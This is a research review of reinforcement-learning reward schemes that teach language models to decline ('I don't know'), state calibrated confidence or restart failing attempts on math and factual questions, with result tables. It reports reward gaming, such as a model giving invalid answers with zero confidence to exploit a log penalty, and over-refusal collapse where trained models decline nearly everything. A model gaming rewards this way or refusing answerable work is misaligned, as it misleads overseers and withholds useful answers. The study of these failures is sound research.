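Bottman and Oblomkov ran the simplest test on mathematics, using GSM8K's grade-school word problems. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 100 steps with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Before training, the model declined about 2% of the test problems, and when it answered training problems, it got 70% right. At that success rate, answering and declining have the same expected reward when λ is 2.34, so the researchers chose penalties above and below that value.

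| Penalty λ | Answering pays above | Runs | Test problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 2 | 99% or more |

As the penalty rose, the model went from declining almost nothing to declining almost everything, and no run ended in between. At a penalty of 2.93, answering should have lost the model points, but within 40 steps its accuracy on the problems it answered had risen past 75%, and answering became worthwhile again. Bottman and Oblomkov describe such a run as a race between the loss of answers and the model's improvement. At a penalty of 9.4, accuracy also rose, to between 77% and 80%, but the model needed 90% for answering to be worthwhile, and it almost stopped answering between steps 40 and 80.

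The penalty mostly changed how often the model declined, and did much less to teach it which problems to decline. In the run with a penalty of 2.93, the model declined only 11% of the harder problems, those it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and 1% of the others. With smaller penalties, it answered most of the problems it should have declined under the reward rule. With the largest penalty, it declined even problems it had solved in all eight attempts.

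GSM8K is an easy set, so this test included few problems that were out of the model's reach. Jha and colleagues used the harder MATH collection, where Granite declined only 0.03% of problems before training, even though the prompt told it to answer only if certain. The rollouts therefore contained too few refusals for GRPO to reinforce. Training with a reward of −0.25 for declining raised accuracy from 46% to 66%, but the trained model never declined.

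They then taught the model to decline by supervised training before reinforcement learning. In one version they labelled the problems that the model got wrong with "I don't know", which uses failed problems in exactly the way a filter prevents. The results depended heavily on the reward for declining:

| Reward for declining | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
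| −0.95 | 25.2% | 5.4% | 69.4% | 27% |
| −0.5 | 21.3% | 44.4% | 33.7% | 39% |
| −0.25 | 8.6% | 81.2% | 10.1% | 46% |
| 0 | 1.9% | 96.1% | 2.0% | 49% |

As the model declines more, a larger share of its answers are right, so the refusals were not random. But the original model was right on 46% of the problems while answering nearly all of them. This training therefore lost most of the model's correct answers and only returned the share that were right to its starting level. Jha and colleagues blame the supervised stage, after which about 60% of responses were "I don't know". Assigning "I don't know" to a random 30% of the problems worked better. With a reward of −0.5, the resulting model got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, so 57% of its answers were right.

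Training on factual questions also transfers poorly to mathematics. *KARL* tested its Llama models on GSM8K after such training. Refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.3% with its own reward and to 3.0% with the ternary reward. Wrong answers fell from 15.8% to 12.6% with its own reward and to 11.5% with the ternary reward, but a binary reward also reduced them to 14.8% with no refusals.

### Rewards that follow the pass rate

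A fixed reward for declining is the same whether the model always fails a question or usually solves it. Two methods vary the reward with the model's success rate, and both were used to train models on factual questions.

TIAR, the method of Pan and colleagues, starts from TruthRL's ternary reward, which is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. It adds 1 − 2p to each refusal's advantage, where p is the share of the group's answers that are correct. This term runs from +1 when every answer is wrong to −1 when every answer is right. Pan and colleagues reason that an answer earns 2p − 1 on average, so declining is worth the opposite. But because declining earns 0, the ternary reward already makes it better than answering by 1 − 2p. The added term leaves the break-even point at 50% and strengthens the incentive to decline below it and to answer above it.

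They add the term after computing the advantages because including it in the reward would affect the other rollouts. On a hard question, it would raise the group's average reward and so lower the advantage of the rare correct answer. When they tried including it in the reward, average accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with TruthRL's reward.

The benefit of the final method is hard to see. Pan and colleagues trained on 656 questions for 20 steps, with one run per setting, and tested the models on AbstentionBench. They scored declining with F1, which is high only if a model declines most of the questions it should and few others. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a higher F1 with TIAR than with the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 test sets, and higher accuracy on 11 of 24. Two equally good methods could easily produce such a split. The abstract reports the best F1 scores in five of six categories,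 but the published results support this only if ties count and a win on either of two models is enough. The benchmark also consists largely of questions nobody could answer as asked, so it is a weak test of how models handle questions that are merely too hard for them.

*To Answer or to Abstain* starts from 1 − p, with p measured before training on a model that never declines. Search agents tend to give up early because declining takes much less work than searching. To counter this, the method, AWA-RL, uses

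reward for declining = 1 − p^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. The method counts any p below 0.05 as 0.05. With γ = 1, declining a question at this floor earns 0.95. With γ = 0.2, which worked best, it earns 0.45. The break-even point falls from a success rate of 50% to about 25%, close to that of the *KARL* reward.

The method also corrects the reward for declining during training. If the agent declines far more often in a batch than the measured pass rates imply, the reward falls towards −1, and if far less often, it rises towards +1.

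| Agent | Reward for declining | Correct | Declined | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| Trained from scratch | Fixed at 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | – |
| Trained from scratch | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| Shown successful searches first | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Shown successful searches first | Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
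| Shown successful searches first | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

Training from scratch produced a working agent with AWA-RL and a useless one without it, probably mostly because of the correction during training. With γ = 1, declining the hardest questions earned up to 0.95 before the correction, nineteen times the fixed reward that had caused the collapse, yet the agent declined only 36% of the questions. Varying the reward helped less for the agent that had seen successful searches. With γ = 0.25, that agent declined 22.5% of the questions, about as many as with the fixed reward of 0.2, and answered two percentage points more of the questions correctly.

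### Could the model have solved them later?

The main objection to rewarding refusals on never-solved problems is that the model might otherwise learn to solve some of them. In the retests, between about 15% and 43% became solvable with the best available help. A model that learns to decline a problem stops making the attempts it would have learned from.

Rewards that depend on the current rollouts only partly avoid this. The *KARL* reward disfavors declining as soon as one rollout succeeds, so it never gives a question a fixed label, but a rollout can succeed only if the model attempts the problem. Suppose a model can now solve a problem 30% of the time but declines it in 90% of rollouts. A group of eight then includes a correct answer about 22% of the time. If the model declines in 99% of rollouts, the figure is about 2%, and the model will take a long time to learn to answer. AWA-RL has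 a different weakness, because it measures p only once, before training, so the measurement goes out of date as the agent improves.

The accuracy figures don't show how much ability is lost in this way. On NaturalQuestions, the model trained on the binary reward got 13.6 points more questions right than the *KARL* model, which declined 40.6% of them. If the two did equally well on the rest, the binary model was right on about a third of the questions that the other declined. Under a penalty of 1, a model should decline such questions, so most of the gap may be an intended result of caution. To measure lost ability, researchers would have to make the cautious model answer every question and compare its pass rates with those of the binary model. *KARL* does not report such a test.

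A common reply is to leave never-solved problems out early in training and bring them back late. The two stages of *KARL* do roughly this, and *KARL* tested how long the first stage should last:

| Share of training spent in the first stage | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| 25% | 40.6% | 40.9% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| 75% | 43.9% | 32.1% | 24.0% |
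| 100% | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% |

When the first stage took up half of training (third row), the model declined 9.4 points fewer questions than in the first row. Correct answers rose by 6.7 points and wrong ones by 2.7, so about 71% of the additional answers were right. As the objection predicts, a model that received the full reward for declining from the start was therefore declining many questions it could have learned to answer. In the last row, the model declined 22.6 points fewer questions than in the third, but only about 35% of the additional answers were right, so the later stage mostly removed wrong answers. These are single runs, and the second row breaks the pattern a little, but the comparison supports delaying the reward for declining.

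*KARL* does not support leaving never-solved problems out completely. Its first stage removed the training signal from never-solved groups in only half of the data. When a binary reward was used for all of the data in that stage, the model never went back to declining. A developer who trains on a standard accuracy recipe and plans to add refusals at the end could easily get the same result.

The binary reward did that damage by punishing refusals in groups with a correct answer. A developer could instead use a ternary reward throughout and discard groups without a correct answer only early in training. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, training would still reinforce refusals in groups where wrong answers outnumber correct ones, so the model might keep refusing some problems until the harder groups return. None of these studies tried that combination. It would require an online filter,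 since an offline filter would have removed many of the problems meant to return.

Starting with a mild penalty and raising it later is another way to delay the incentive to decline. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the idea on logic puzzles with two possible verdicts. One earned a fixed reward without proof, which made it a safe choice like "I don't know". The other earned more, but only if a program accepted the model's supporting work. Three runs began with a payoff that made the safe choice slightly better than trying. The share of puzzles on which the model tried fell to between 4% and 15%, and reached only 20–47% by the end. In three other runs, the safe choice earned nothing at first, then switched to the same payoff. In those runs, the model never tried on fewer than 67% of the puzzles.

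The same work offers a rule for when to switch, whereas *KARL* simply changes stage halfway. For refusals, the rule would be to raise the penalty to λ once the model is right on more than λ/(1 + λ) of the problems it answers. In the GSM8K runs, the model still declined 1–3% of problems after 100 steps at the lowest setting, which suggests that a mild early penalty need not eliminate refusals. But Bottman and Oblomkov did not test the full schedule on "I don't know".

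The case for delaying a reward for declining is probably stronger in mathematics than for factual questions, because repeated attempts at a hard problem sometimes turn up a method that works, while a model can't work out a fact it has never seen by trying again. But the only tests of how long to delay the reward used short factual answers with no written reasoning. In mathematics, the models also declined so rarely at first that a developer would have to introduce some refusals into the rollouts, then keep them there through the weeks or months of training when the reward for them is weak.

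## Can declining be taught without the discarded problems?

Declining can be taught only partly without the discarded problems. Developers can teach a model to notice missing information, state its confidence, or abandon a failing attempt without rewarding "I don't know" on problems it fails. Training on deliberately unanswerable problems does little for answerable problems beyond the model's ability. Training on stated confidence covers such problems, but some of its signal comes from groups that a correctness filter would discard. Training a model to start again gives the most encouraging evidence, because the model held back from answering problems it couldn't solve, but it kept trying and never declined.

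### Problems made unanswerable on purpose

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to say "I don't know" and explain what a question lacks. They began with supervised training on about 4,600 worked examples. They then ran GRPO on original and rewritten problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, with roughly 30% unanswerable and 70% answerable. Besides a point for correct format, the rewards were:

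| Type of problem | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | none exists | 0 | 0.3, or 1.0 with a correct account of what is missing |

If a problem asks for x² + y but never defines y, the model earns the full reward only if it points out that y is undefined. A small language model compares the trained model's explanation with a reference. The results below come from a test set of about 2,900 questions in several subjects.

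| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Starting model, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable problems | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Trained without the −1 penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
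| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the method preserves performance on answerable questions. That is true compared with the starting model, but the version trained without unanswerable problems scored ten points higher on those questions. Putting five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, produced most of the increase in declining without any training.

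Abstain-R1's −1 penalty for refusing applies to every answerable problem, however hard. Suppose a group of eight contains six wrong answers and two refusals. The wrong answers earn 0 and the refusals −1, so GRPO gives them advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. The ternary reward gives the same advantages with the signs reversed. Abstain-R1 therefore learns to guess on problems beyond its ability. A filter that discards groups with no correct answers would help here, because it would remove these groups from training.

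A filter that counts a proper refusal as correct still discards unanswerable problems that the model rarely declines. The starting model declined 9.4% of unanswerable questions, and at that rate about 45% of groups of eight responses would contain no refusal. After the supervised stage alone, the model declined 51.9%, which would reduce the share of groups without a refusal to about 0.3%.

### Does spotting a missing premise carry over to hard problems?

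A model can detect that a question is incomplete and still answer it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model detected the problem in 45.3% of incomplete questions but declined to answer only 18.6% of them. Training with ordinary GRPO on a mixture of complete and incomplete problems raised these figures to 64.7% and 52.7%. The paper's own method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model judge whether a question is answerable before solving it, and stop if it isn't. With this method, the model detected 88.7% and declined 88.5%.

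The procedure has the model judge whether a question is answerable, not whether the model itself can answer it. An olympiad problem with all its premises is answerable, so a model that followed the procedure perfectly would attempt it and could still end with a guess.

Gu and colleagues came close to testing transfer directly. They gave 450 answerable olympiad-level problems to two models before and after ordinary GRPO training. The share solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 86.4% to 86.9% for one model and from 76.7% to 77.8% for the other, gains of two and five problems. After training, the models still failed about 59 and 100 of the problems in all eight attempts. Gu and colleagues don't report how often the models declined those problems, which would have answered the question. They do report that unproductive hesitation fell by 40% and 28%, which hardly suggests that the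 models grew more doubtful about hard problems.

The answerable questions that these models wrongly decline offer some indirect evidence of whether the models have learned to recognise their limits. A model that had learned this would mostly decline questions it would have got wrong. Comparing each cautious model with a less cautious version gives a rough estimate of how many of the declined questions it would have got wrong, assuming that both do equally well on the remaining questions.

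| Cautious model | Less cautious version | Extra answerable questions declined | Correct answers lost | Implied accuracy on the extra refusals | Less cautious version's accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-R1 | Trained without unanswerable problems | 19.9 points | 10.3 points | 52% | 68% |
| Abstain-R1 without the −1 penalty | Abstain-R1 | 15.8 points | 11.1 points | 70% | 72% |
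| Judge-Then-Solve, DeepSeek 14B | Starting model | 7.6 points | 5.0 points | 66% | 92% |
| Judge-Then-Solve, Qwen3-30B | Starting model | 5.3 points | 4.1 points | 77% | 98% |

In three of the four rows, the declined questions were clearly harder than average, so the training may also teach some sense of difficulty. But in every row the model would have got more than half of them right, so under a penalty of 1 it should have answered them. The assumption is also shaky for Judge-Then-Solve, which shortened responses to answerable questions by at least half and so may have lowered accuracy somewhat on the rest.

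*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separately rewards a model for labeling contradictory problems "unsolvable" and for labeling problems too hard for it "beyond capacity". The reward for the second label rises as the group's pass rate falls below a threshold, so it is largest on problems where no rollout is correct, which a correctness filter would remove.

With unsolvable problems in the training data, Qwen3-4B's detection of them rose from 38.8% to 87.5%, mostly on logic puzzles and mazes, but it reached only 40.4% on altered AIME problems. Models trained without unsolvable problems did not learn to detect them, so experience with problems that are merely hard doesn't seem to teach this skill. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) also rewards clarifying questions and conditional answers, but its evidence likewise comes mainly from logically incomplete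 questions.

### Rewarding stated confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model end each response with a confidence between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR, subtracts a Brier score from the usual reward for correctness. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. At a confidence of 0.8, a correct answer scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and a wrong one scores −0.64. At a confidence of 0.1, a wrong answer scores −0.01.

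The model earns the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model states a confidence of 0.3 and 0.57 if it states 0.9. When the stated confidence equals the true chance p, the average reward is p². Because p² rises with p, the model can't gain by deliberately giving a bad answer and stating low confidence in it.

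Damani and colleagues prove that other scoring rules that favour honest confidence give the same protection if their penalties are bounded and the reward for a correct answer is large enough. A logarithmic penalty has no upper limit and lacks this protection. In a simple guessing game, a model trained with this penalty learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, while the RLCR model guessed right 34.4% of the time.

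Their main experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. They removed one or both of the necessary passages from two thirds of the training examples. The table gives the expected calibration error, which measures both overconfidence and underconfidence. The comparison model trained to abstain received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer.

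| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On mathematics, a separately trained RLCR model scored 72.7% with a calibration error of 0.10, while a model trained with a binary reward scored 72.9% with a calibration error of 0.26. The benefit was smaller for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with a binary reward.

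Damani and colleagues also worry that a model rewarded for abstaining may stop learning from difficult questions, but their figures show little sign of it. When prompted never to abstain, the abstention-trained model got 62.1% right, within a percentage point of the binary-reward model. This is close to the test for lost ability that *KARL* lacks. But the model answered from supplied passages, and Damani and colleagues don't report how often it abstained when free to.

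A developer could make a model decline by withholding any answer whose confidence is below a threshold, for example 0.5 when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. The developer can change the threshold without retraining the model. How well this works depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which calibration error doesn't measure. A model that always stated its average accuracy would have almost no calibration error, but its confidence wouldn't show which problems to decline. In mathematics, RLCR gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one about 67% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Adding a short supervised stage raised this to 78%, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

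### What the filter does to confidence

RLCR can train a model on answerable problems that it can't solve. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, four with a stated confidence of 0.9 and four with 0.1. The first four each earn a reward of −0.81 and the others −0.01, so GRPO can use the difference to lower the model's stated confidence. A filter that checks for differences in reward keeps this group, but one that requires a correct answer discards it.

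Discarding such groups also biases the remaining pass rates upward. Every surviving group of eight has at least one correct answer, so its pass rate is at least 12.5%. For a problem with a true pass rate of 5%, the surviving groups average about 15%, and a model that learned only from them would settle on a confidence near 15%. With groups of 32, the size that Damani and colleagues used, the average is about 6%. Larger groups therefore remove most of the bias on rarely solved problems, but a problem that the model never solves still contributes nothing to training.

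For their mathematics data, Damani and colleagues kept problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved between 0% and 70% of the time. This filter removed only easy problems and kept those the model never solved.

### Training confidence separately from reasoning

Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in a single reward puts the two in conflict. When right answers tend to carry more confidence than wrong ones, making right answers more likely also raises average confidence, but an overconfident model needs lower confidence. Their argument treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed. Accuracy also rises, which narrows the gap between the two, so the conflict may be weaker than the proof implies.

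Their method gives the two parts of a response separate advantages. It rewards the reasoning and answer for correctness alone, and the confidence statement for being close to a mixture of the group's pass rate and the correctness of the individual answer. The separation mainly recovered accuracy. Over five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B reached an accuracy of 60.8%, compared with 56.5% for RLCR and 57.4% or 60.4% for GRPO, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Calibration error was 0.128, only slightly below RLCR's 0.139.

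Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy to recover, and the disagreement is hard to resolve because the models and data differ. But they found that separation matters when the reward covers only calibration. Accuracy fell to zero when that reward applied to the whole response, since an empty answer with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated, but was 62.0% when it applied only to the confidence part.

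Training the reasoning and the confidence statements separately suits never-solved problems. When every answer in a group is wrong, the reasoning has an advantage of zero, but confidence statements that differ still earn different rewards. Training on the group can therefore teach the model to state low confidence without rewarding it for giving up. A developer who wants to filter by correctness could apply the filter only to the reasoning and still train the confidence statements on these problems.

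An estimator trained after reinforcement learning avoids the filter. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict from a language model's internal activations whether the current attempt would succeed, and stopped the attempt when the estimate fell too low. On olympiad problems, Phi-3-mini got 16% right when it answered everything. When the network stopped 90% of attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best alternative.

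A network trained only on GSM8K's grade-school problems did nearly as well on the olympiad problems as one trained on olympiad problems. Signs of failure evidently carry over from easy problems to hard ones, which has not been shown for missing premises. But the language model itself doesn't learn to decline, and stopping 90% of attempts also loses more than half of the correct answers.

### Letting the model start again

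In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to abandon an unpromising attempt by saying that it would be better to redo the question. For each problem, the software samples eight solutions, cuts each off at a random point and has the model continue each fragment eight times. The eight continuations of one fragment form a group. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and a decision to start again earns the estimated chance of success from a fresh start:

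P(correct) × (1 − P(redo)^R) / (1 − P(redo))

The software estimates both probabilities from the continuations of the other seven fragments. R is the number of rounds allowed, here five. If 20% of those continuations are correct and 30% choose to redo, starting again earns about 0.29, so it is better than continuing when the current attempt has less than a 29% chance of success.

The rate of redoing rose from 0.5% to over 30%. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, four in mathematics and one in science, after training with the same number of generated tokens.

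| Model | *DAPO* | Re² |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.4% | 52.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.9% | 60.5% |

Some of the gain comes from extra computation at test time, because the Re² models could try again until they gave an answer. When Wang and colleagues allowed both methods the same number of samples and took a majority vote, Re² could do worse with few samples but was ahead with more than 64.

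During training, groups in which every continuation was wrong gradually became groups in which the model chose to redo every time. On test problems that the untrained model never solved, the Re² model nearly always chose to redo, while the *DAPO* model often gave wrong answers with muddled reasoning. The test set had 70 problems from two contests, so the never-solved subset was small.

The reward cannot have taught this directly on problems the model never solved. If none of the other continuations is correct, P(correct) is zero, so starting again earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. All the rewards in such a group are identical, so the software filters it out. The model must have learned to hold back by training on problems it sometimes solved, then generalised to those it never solved. This is the best evidence that discarding never-solved problems need not stop a model from recognising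 them.

A correctness filter would still remove part of the training signal for declining. When one fragment leads only to wrong answers and redos while other fragments of the same problem succeed, redoing earns more reward than a wrong answer. The group of attempts from that fragment therefore directly teaches the model to abandon a bad start, even though none of them is correct. Wang and colleagues keep this group because their filter removes groups with identical rewards, and the rewards here differ.

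Choosing to redo did not let the model decline, though, because the software in the tests resampled until the model gave an answer, so even a hopeless problem ended in a guess. A developer could instead return "I don't know" after, say, five redos in a row. On a problem where the model chose to redo 97% of the time, it would reach that limit in about 86% of cases. At a redo rate of 30%, it would almost never reach it. Wang and colleagues did not test such a rule.

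### The three substitutes compared

| | Unanswerable problems | Stated confidence | Starting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Altered problems with labels; for Abstain-R1, also an account of what is missing | Ordinary problems with known answers, preferably including never-solved ones | Ordinary problems with known answers |
| Effect on accuracy | Abstain-R1 got 10 points fewer right than without unanswerable problems; Judge-Then-Solve lost 4–5 points against its starting models | None to about 4 points lost with RLCR; little or none when trained separately | Gains of about 3 to 6 points over *DAPO*, partly from extra attempts |
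| With a filter that counts correct answers | Works if a proper refusal counts as correct and the model already refuses sometimes | Loses the signal from all-wrong groups and overstates confidence on hard problems | Loses groups that contain only wrong answers and redos |
| Answerable problems beyond the model's ability | Not directly tested; at best a weak effect | Reached if the all-wrong groups stay | The model holds back, but doesn't decline |
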